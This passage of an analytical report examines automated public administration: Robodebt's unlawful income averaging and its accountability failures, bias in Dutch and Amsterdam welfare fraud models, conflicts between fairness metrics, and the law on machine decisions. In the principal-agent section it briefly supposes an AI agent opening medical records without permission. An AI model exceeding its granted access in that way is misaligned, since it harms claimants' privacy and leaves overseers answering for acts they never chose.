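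As in the Dutch student grant system, turning the law into code changed it. Robodebt replaced a legal test of actual fortnightly income with a division sum. Gualdi and Cordella describe a further step, in which designers seal the code off from outside interference so that it runs the same way every time. In Robodebt, that step removed the officer who might have telephoned the employer.

### A burden of proof that many people could not meet

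DHS used to gather evidence before it raised a debt. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, for earnings that could go back five years. DHS had said on its website that people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some people were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

The design made it harder for people to reply. DHS staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, to push people online, because the predicted savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. Letters to former claimants went to whatever address DHS still held. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 the scheme had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of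 those who had gone through the online process.

The notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the debt. Recipients could not tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful, which made it very hard to challenge (UTS, 2023). People who logged on and confirmed their annual earnings got no warning that the system would use the answer to average their income. Others first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

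On the ladder from assistant to decision-maker, Robodebt was a system that both made decisions and carried them out. Murray and colleagues quote the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission also called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

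From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers had reviewed in a year. The averaging rule repeated its mistake for everyone with an uneven income, whereas an officer who misread a payslip would have wronged one person. The savings in staff time also shrank, because the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

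### The warnings and the forums that heard them

The legal flaw was known before the software existed. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

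By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In Bovens's terms, accountability had failed at the first stage, because officials had not told Cabinet what it was approving.

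The public learned of the damage within months of the full launch. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about false debts, unfair penalties and the difficulty of finding old records. Newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The government insisted the system had not changed and attacked its critics in the media.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. DSS obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", although the opinion cited no statute or case. It gave the Ombudsman this opinion but at first withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed it over and said that DHS had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The royal commission found this was untrue. In April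 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then used his report as proof that Robodebt was legal, which made the scheme harder to challenge.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. DHS disagreed with these rulings but did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level. It reassessed the individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so later applicants could not easily rely on them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

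Two Federal Court cases in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, government lawyers warned DHS that it had no legal basis for the debt, and DHS recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same view in September, and the government then settled the second case. In November the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

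Carney asks what would have happened if Robodebt had been just as inaccurate but lawful, or had used a sophisticated machine-learning model. He doubts that either version would have ended under the safeguards of the time without a change of government. That is speculation, but the history supports it. Robodebt continued through scrutiny by the press, the Ombudsman, parliamentary committees and the tribunal until a court stopped it on a point of law.

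### Repayments and sanctions

Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. In May 2020 the government announced refunds, which came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, and it cancelled unpaid debts. Carney puts the total repaid or written off at A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Before that settlement, Murray and colleagues put the scheme's net cost at about A$565 million.

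Consequences for individual officials took longer. The royal commission recommended civil and criminal referrals in a sealed chapter and sent six people's cases to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes the NACC's statement that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction. The public service's own disciplinary body could impose sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that this body had by then found four serving and three former officials in breach of their duties, with seven inquiries still open.

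These sanctions have little effect on someone who has left. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended amending the law to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads, and to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials. Automation widens this gap because a system may still be producing decisions years after the people who designed and approved it have left.

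The NACC later changed course and opened an investigation in April 2025. NACC (2026) announced on 11 March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Independent MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) gives their former positions. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Morrison was also among the six, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, but the NACC made no corruption finding against him.

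Neither case went to prosecutors. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court could not use key statements made to the investigators.

Both findings concern what an official told other officials, not the formula. The NACC was looking for corruption in a few specific events, so it did not have to decide who was to blame for the debts as a whole. Still, the case shows the many hands problem. Investigators could attribute a false statement to one person, but lawyers, managers, ministers and programmers had all contributed to 794,000 wrong debts.

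The royal commission also recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It proposed a body to audit automated decision systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle and promised to consider a legal framework and an audit body. Carney judges that people again have adequate ways to correct an error in their own case, but that an agency could still keep the workings of a new scheme secret. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that reviewers in some current programmes can only order the system to decide again. If so, the system may apply the same faulty rule to a person who appeals.

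### Delegating to a machine

Economists and political scientists would recognise a principal-agent problem in all this. A principal hands work to an agent who acts on the principal's behalf, usually knows more about the work and may not do it as the principal wishes. "Agent" has a broader meaning here than in "agentic AI" and can include a clerk, a contractor or a benefits calculator. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the theory to public bodies that delegate to AI. They identify three points of tension:

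- assessability, or whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions;
- dependency, or whether the government can still take the work back;
- contestability, or whether anyone can challenge a decision and get it corrected.

A human agent may neglect the work because his interests differ from the principal's. Software has no interests, but its output can still depart from what the government wanted if the data are biased or somebody has stated the goal badly. Principals normally monitor agents and reward or punish them, but a government can only monitor software, and this becomes harder as the model becomes more complex. The government's position also weakens over time if it dismisses the staff who used to do the work, because it can then no longer credibly threaten to drop the system or its vendor.

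Robodebt fits this theory only in part. DHS could understand the formula, and the software applied it as DHS had instructed. The more serious failures were between people in the chain of accountability that ran from DHS to Cabinet, parliament and finally voters. At several links in that chain, somebody withheld or misstated what the scheme did. Treating the software as the agent that needs control can draw attention away from the officials who control it.

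Agentic AI brings back the more familiar problem of an agent exceeding its instructions. If an agent handling the cleaner's claim opened medical records without permission, the housing office would have to answer for an act it had not chosen.

Wuttke and colleagues also ran a pre-registered survey experiment in the United Kingdom to test how people react to delegation. Participants read descriptions of tax, welfare or bail services run by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the description highlighted one of the three tensions.

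The paper calls this risk "failure by success". An AI system works well at first, the government extends it, and the loss of control becomes apparent only once it is hard to reverse. The experiment supports the claim about attitudes, at least for people responding to a short text. It did not follow an agency over time, so the dependency is still a prediction. Perceived control also differs from actual control, and Robodebt's victims would have been worse off if a reassuring letter had persuaded them that the debts were correct.

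### Whether software is easier to inspect than an official

Defenders of automation can reply that human offices were never very transparent. No file would have shown that a Dutch department head refused a student a grant because he had seen the student arrive by car. An official asked to explain a refusal may give a respectable reason he thought of afterwards. He also cannot repeat the decision under test conditions, because he remembers the case and may be less tired or irritable the second time.

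Software can record every input, the version of the rule it applied and the result. An auditor can run the cleaner's claim again without the back pay and see whether the answer changes, then do the same with 10,000 invented claims. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists greater accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits. A consistent mistake is easier to find than a different mistake by each of 500 officials, and correcting the rule corrects the mistake for everyone.

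Even Robodebt supports this argument. A tester with the formula and a hundred files showing people's real fortnightly pay could probably have found the flaw in a day. But to establish what the people around the formula had known and done, the Robodebt Royal Commission held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. The fixed rule may also have helped with the refunds, since the government could look for debts that used averaging. If thousands of officers had each made their own rough estimates, finding the victims would have been much harder.

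But DHS did not let outsiders test the formula, and kept using it after the tribunal had found the error. Software is easier to inspect only for people who have access to it, and inspection changes little unless they can also make the agency stop. Rerunning a system shows only whether the same input gives the same output, and Robodebt would have passed that test. To find the error, a tester needed payslips or some other independent record of the right answer.

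The advantage is greatest for fixed rules. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and its vendor may replace it before an appeal is heard, so an agency would need to keep the exact version with the case file. An agent also produces a long trail of actions. Schmitz and colleagues want agencies to supervise agents continuously, test the whole system before using it and submit it to outside audit, but they note that no established framework for auditing agents exists. Few of the German organisations in their study had logging or oversight requirements specific to AI.

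They also point out that an agent answering citizens' questions might need the IT, customer service and data units to cooperate, so somebody has to assign responsibility for each part. If such an agent mishandled the cleaner's claim, a tribunal could use a complete log to find which step went wrong, but not which of the three units should answer for it, unless the agency had settled this beforehand.

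## How does bias enter automated administration, and is it worse than human bias?

Embedded bias is a systematic disadvantage to a group that comes from a system's data, target, design or use. It can arise without a prejudiced official or a field for ethnicity in the database. If an office investigates one group more often than another for no good reason, the pattern is visible only across many claims, so even a complete log of one claim will not show it.

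### How bias gets into a system

Bias can enter through the target, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict. An office may want to find fraud, but it has no list of everyone who committed it, so developers train the model on something the office did record. Amsterdam trained a welfare model on whether past applications were "investigation worthy". According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If the target is instead something like "incorrect form", the model will give high scores even to honest people who make mistakes because they read the language poorly or because their income changes every month.

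Records also depend on whom an office has checked. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants both have a fraud rate of 5%, but the office checked a random 10% of group A and a random 20% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frauds | 500 | 500 |
| Checks | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds on record | 50 | 100 |
| Recorded frauds per claimant | 0.5% | 1% |
| Frauds found per check | 5% | 5% |

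A model trained on recorded frauds rates group B as twice as risky. If the office divides next year's 3,000 checks in proportion to these scores, it again makes 2,000 checks in group B and 1,000 in the other group. It finds 100 and 50 frauds, which seems to confirm the model. If the office instead checks the people with the highest scores first, all 3,000 checks could go to group B. It would then investigate 2,850 honest people in that group and miss all 500 frauds in the other.

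The remedy is to count frauds per check, as in the last row of the table. This works only if the checks were random, and officials usually check people who look suspicious to them. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, therefore advise Dutch welfare offices to add random samples to the cases a risk profile selects. A thousand random checks per group would find about 50 frauds in each.

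Removing sensitive fields from the data doesn't remove bias, because other fields can act as proxies for them. A postcode may indicate ethnicity, and irregular working hours may indicate migrant status in a town where migrants do most of the shift work. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) examined a Dutch system for detecting misuse of grants for students living away from home. The system selected vocational students and students from racialised groups for checks more often than others. Type of course, a seemingly neutral field, acts as a proxy wherever minority students are more likely to take vocational courses.

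A system can also work less well for some people than for others. Suppose software matches claimants to tax records by name, and the match fails for 1% of names in the local spelling but 5% of names that clerks have transliterated from another alphabet. If each group files 10,000 claims, the software will raise 100 false alarms for the first group and 500 for the second, even if both groups behave the same way.

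Bias can also enter after the model has produced its scores, and an office that tests only its software will miss it. If officials telephone some claimants to clear up a warning but send others straight to the fraud team, the investigations are unfair even if the scores were fair. The Dutch experiment points to the same risk, because people followed a negative prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype.

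Language models that summarise case notes could have a similar effect without scoring anyone. If a summary describes a woman's difficulties in milder words than a man's, an official who relies on it may think she needs less help. The office can test for this by changing only the claimant's sex in several hundred files and comparing the summaries from before and after the change.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

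In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a model selected claims for checking, and officials then demanded money back under a harsh reading of the law. People often merge these two steps and say that an algorithm ruined families. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, for example, write that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud.

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority settles the exact amount afterwards. The state's share is up to 96% for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents pay the rest and must be able to prove that they did.

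From 2013 the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score how likely each application was to be inaccurate. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. One of its many indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reported that low incomes also raised the score. The tax authority acknowledged that this had been the case since at least March 2016.

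A high score led an official to review the file, but the official could not see what information had produced the score. According to Amnesty International, selection for review also stopped the family's payments immediately. The model was therefore more than an assistant, since its output cut off a benefit before anyone had found a mistake.

In its 2020 findings on the model, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority had discriminated and broken data protection law by using nationality to select people for investigation without any further sign of fraud. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, summarises these findings in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), which it wrote at the Dutch parliament's request.

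How much a parent had to repay depended on Article 26 of the benefits law, not on the model. The article said that a parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery". Under the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not prove the full personal contribution had to return the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays a low-income mother €11,520 of that, and she pays the other €480. If she can prove only €400 of her share, she has to repay all €11,520 because of an €80 gap. A high-income parent with the same gap would owe about €4,000.

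The law did not require this reading. In 2009 the government's legal adviser, the State Advocate, recommended assessing each case individually, but the tax authority did not follow the advice. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court upheld the strict approach until October 2019, when it reversed its position and applied the principle of proportionality. The legislature shares the blame because it passed the law without a usable hardship clause after the Council of State had warned against doing so.

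Officials could also label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000, the authority added a finding of intent or gross negligence by default. Parents with this finding could not repay in instalments. Between 2012 and 2019, some 25,000 to 35,000 people received this finding, which later proved unjustified in 94% of cases. The 94% includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents what it was, so not all of these parents had proved their innocence.

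Some of the harm probably did not involve the model. A special anti-fraud team, which took tips from staff about possible organisers of fraud, assumed that 80% of benefit recipients were "bad". In one investigation of a childminding agency, the authority unlawfully stopped payments to whole groups of parents and eventually found no fraud.

The tax authority also had a financial motive. Amnesty International reports that the authority had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and by the middle of that year 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

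The model and the repayment rule together did more harm than either would have done alone. The model sent more foreign and low-income parents for review, and the rule then took the most from those on low incomes because the state had paid them the most. If repayments had been proportionate, these parents would still have faced discriminatory checks and interrupted payments, but their debts would have been much smaller. Random checks under the same rule would have left debts just as ruinous, but spread more evenly. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model, and the Venice Commission said it could not establish which failing had caused which harm.

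### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had this history in mind when it began to design Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. A caseworker normally reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors by having Smart Check do the first screening. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

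The safeguards went well beyond those of the childcare model:

- The model used 15 factors, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.
- They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which is a glass-box model.
- The entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* says that one employee would check each warning, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff also received training on automation bias.
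- The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop the project. It argued that the intrusion was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its criticism led the developers to drop age and other variables, but the project continued.

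The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city then ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

The first version was clearly skewed by nationality, even though nationality had been removed from its inputs. According to Lighthouse Reports, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

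The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the records carry the label. If each labelled Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, both groups appear to have 50. Unlabelled Western cases count for less and unlabelled non-Western cases for more, so each group still adds up to 100. The model is then much less likely to give high scores to factors that merely indicate nationality. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam changed the weights in these directions.

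In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal testing also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

| | Nationality group facing more wrongful flags | Sex facing more wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
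| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | The city made no correction |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The live model also led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The comparison is rough because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no human results from the same months. The cut-off score was probably part of the problem, since the model was trained on files in which more than half the cases were doubtful and the city then applied it to a population with far fewer doubtful cases. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations.

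The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged a tenth of them. A gap of 22% would mean that 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in almost one pilot in five. If the model wrongly flagged three in ten, chance would be a poor explanation for the same 22% gap. Smaller groups are even harder to test. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model with equal results for migrants overall might still treat migrant women unfairly, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

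The research platform openresearch.amsterdam reports that, in the pilot's final evaluation, Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives a less favourable account of performance, which deserves more weight because it is more detailed and draws on tests Lighthouse designed itself. However, the city ran those tests on its own computers to protect applicants' data, and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The city said it stopped the pilot because it could not be sure that the model did not discriminate, which is consistent with both accounts.

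Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked another 12 months to refine the model. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to screening by caseworkers, whose own bias had not been corrected in a comparable way.

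### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Amsterdam had to define fairness before it could test for it. The city decided that applicants should be wrongly flagged at the same rate whatever their nationality. If 10% of Dutch applicants faced a needless investigation, 10% of other applicants should too.

Another standard is equal error rates, which means that people with correct applications should have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in every group, and incorrect applications should have the same chance of getting through. A different standard requires equally reliable scores, so that a flag is right equally often in every group. A model generally cannot meet both standards if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of incorrect applications.

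Suppose half the applications in group A and a fifth of those in group B are incorrect. In both groups, the model flags 80% of incorrect applications and 20% of correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 100 |
| Incorrect applications | 50 | 20 |
| Incorrect and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Correct but flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, yet only half of the flags in group B are right. To make 80% of them right while still catching 16 incorrect applications, the model could wrongly flag only 4 of the 80 correct ones, or 5%, compared with 20% in group A. An honest person in group A would then be four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B.

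In general, the share of flags that are right is pT / (pT + (1 − p)F), where p is the base rate, T is the share of incorrect applications that the model flags, and F is the share of correct ones that it flags. If two groups have the same T and F but different base rates, the share of flags that are right must differ between them unless F is zero, meaning the model never flags a correct application.

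The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for Amsterdam's first model show the same conflict in practice.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of correct applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. These percentages imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others deserved investigation. Human staff decided which applications deserved it, so their decisions may have created part of the difference. As with the two groups of 10,000, different recorded rates do not prove different behaviour.

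Reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongful flags but widened the gap in reliability. It also widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants. Full equality on every measure is mathematically impossible, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another.

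The choice of measure depends on who should bear the consequences of mistakes. If an investigation means a home visit, the risk to honest applicants matters most. If it means a short telephone call, a city might care more about how reliable its flags are. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, considered such questions political and ethical, and regretted that councillors heard about the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot. A good result on one measure also does not settle whether a model is lawful. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far the statistical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

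### What an audit's numbers mean

The size of a test affects how its results should be read. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score almost a million claims a year for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the department's internal fairness analyses and, according to Computer Weekly, said the model "displays consistent, statistically significant bias". The analyses of this model and other pilot tools found disparities by age and nationality, among other characteristics.

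"Statistically significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, not that the gap is large. If a model flagged 5.1% of one group of 500,000 people and 5.0% of another the same size, the difference would be significant by the usual test. It would put 500 extra people under suspicion, but it would be a much smaller problem than the one in Amsterdam's first model. The DWP could show how large its gap is by publishing the rates for each group.

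A high share of false alarms also needs to be compared with the share that random checks would produce. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty International's finding that 90% of the cases opened through a Danish model were not fraud. The model is used to find people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. If 3% of claimants had done so, 97% of random checks would find no fraud, and the model would be about three times as good at finding it. If 10% had, the model would be no better than random checks.

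Amnesty's stronger objection is that the Danish model relies on nationality to choose whom to check. Even an accurate model that does this subjects honest foreigners to more checks because of what other foreigners have done. Amnesty International (2026) has since assessed government risk profiling more broadly, with examples from Denmark, France and the Netherlands, and concluded that automated profiling had led to human rights violations in many cases.

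### The human baseline

Before introducing a model, Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers for bias, which few governments do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, and women more often than men. This result comes from one city and one task, but it shows that an office can have a bias for years without knowing it, and that the bias may not be the one its critics suspect, such as harsher treatment of migrants.

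The usual checks on human decisions would not have found this pattern. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council, describes them. A second person checks every welfare decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the office does not ask about religion or origin. Between 2021 and 2023 the office received 301 complaints about how staff treated people, but it did not sort them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had mentioned discrimination in their description. An applicant who faces a needless investigation cannot know whether someone with a different passport would have avoided it, so she is unlikely to complain of discrimination even if it occurred.

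Human decisions also vary between officials. In Amsterdam, whether an application was labelled doubtful depended partly on which official applied the label, and Dutch student grant officials once gave a girl less money because she could sew. Such judgements are unfair even if they cancel out on average, but a person who gets a bad decision from one official may get a better one from another.

Suppose one of a housing office's 20 officials always refuses foreign applicants who have received back pay. Such an applicant has a 5% chance of being assigned to him, and if she is, a colleague who reviews the case will probably decide differently. If a model with the same flaw decides every case, it refuses all of these applicants, even when they reapply.

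Human errors can also follow a pattern. Amsterdam's caseworkers as a group shared a bias in the same direction, and the Dutch anti-fraud team's belief that 80% of recipients were "bad" worked like a rule in a program. Models can also make errors more varied if each office uses a different one. So the comparison between human and automated bias depends more on how many decisions share an error than on whether a person or a machine made it.

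A shared error does the most damage when it takes effect before anyone checks and nobody compares results between groups. The childcare model had both problems, and NL Times reports that it was in use from April 2013 to July 2020. Such neglect is not unusual. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

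When somebody does compare results, a shared system becomes an advantage, because one correction reaches everyone. The Venice Commission points out that nobody would normally discover the bias in officials' past decisions without collecting many of them in one place, as developers do to train a model. It suggests keeping anonymised training data so that others can look for bias later. An office could collect past decisions and check them for bias, yet still leave new decisions to its staff.

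The AI ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked the Pulitzer Center why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. A single flaw in a model can affect many people, which is a good reason to test the model before using it but doesn't justify leaving caseworkers untested. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping the pilot meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases.

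De Zwart doubts that a city has any right to judge people's future behaviour from past data, so he rejects better testing as a solution. He asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a model could also be biased, and some groups would then receive fewer offers of help. But a person it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation of their bank account.

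## When may a public body lawfully let a machine decide?

A model that treats every group fairly may still be unlawful to use, because a public body has only the powers the law gives it and must use them through a fair procedure. Automation is most clearly lawful when a statute expressly permits it and the rules leave no room for judgment. The hardest cases are those where an official signs the decision but software has in effect made it.

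### Whether a minister's power extends to software

When a British statute gives a power to a minister, officials normally use it in the minister's name. Lawyers call this the *Carltona* principle, after a 1943 case in which the owners of a factory requisitioned in wartime objected that an official had made the order. According to *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, a digest of the case law, the court held that the official had acted as the minister, not as a delegate. *Government Powers*, a 2020 seminar by barristers at Francis Taylor Building, explains that the minister remains responsible for what officials do with the power.

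Under formal delegation in Australia, by contrast, delegates must apply their own discretion and sign in their own names, and the decisions are legally theirs, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022). Both arrangements assume that a person makes the decision.

*Carltona* also has limits when the decision-maker is human. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the detention order, and the court held that the Secretary of State had to make it personally. Daly explains in *Escape from Carltona* that the judges gave weight to the seriousness of a decision that could leave somebody detained indefinitely.

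Lord Sales, a justice of the same court, warned government lawyers in a lecture, *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), that nobody can assume *Carltona* covers an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows delegation to a machine. He said the first question for any public body is whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. He thought this might not be a significant issue where AI only helps an official who actively decides. The lecture does not bind any court, but it shows how a senior judge would approach a question that remains open.

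The case for extending *Carltona* to software is that the principle rests on practical necessity. Ministers cannot read every file, and a department with a million claims may not have enough officials to read them either. The minister would still answer to Parliament for the software. The case against is that a minister can tell officials to look out for unusual cases and discipline any who ignore them, but software with no field for back pay has to be rewritten before it can take back pay into account.

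A third possibility is to treat the software as a tool, like a calculator. The minister or an official decides that income of 1,500 or more means refusal, and the machine does the sum. This seems sound where the sum alone decides the case. But the cleaner is over the limit only because of her back pay, which the law lets an official disregard. Somebody has to choose whether to disregard it, and that choice is hard to call a calculation. Albania's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it held that Diella could not take over a public body's power.

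### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

Even when an agency has the power to decide, the law might not recognise a computer's output as a decision. On this ground, the Federal Court of Australia rejected a taxpayer's claim that he had settled a large debt (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. After speaking to both men, an officer typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter, which the officer did not read before it was sent. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this sum as "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the office formally decided to waive only a very small part of the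 interest.

According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the first letter, and so could not decide again. All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear his debt. Two of them still ruled against him, reasoning that a decision normally requires both a conclusion that somebody reaches by a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had not considered waiving the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority.

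The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its officer had meant something else. He compared the case to that of an official who dictates one thing and signs another without checking. He also thought the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

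The majority thought such mix-ups would be rare and accepted that their description of a decision might not fit every legal question. The case involved a person who had used a template, so it did not settle what happens when nobody was supposed to think about the file. Applying the same test in that situation could have awkward results. If software granted the cleaner's benefit and she signed a lease because of it, the office might later claim that it had never decided anything. If the software refused her, the office might argue that she had no decision to appeal. The test could also harm the office, since a debt notice would rest on a decision that nobody had made.

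Kerr's approach would protect people who rely on official letters, but it would also hold the public to some mistakes. A legislature can avoid the problem by treating the computer's output as the agency's decision in law, as Kerr noted Australia had already done in its law on registering business names. Such a law settles who is responsible but does not ensure that the output is correct.

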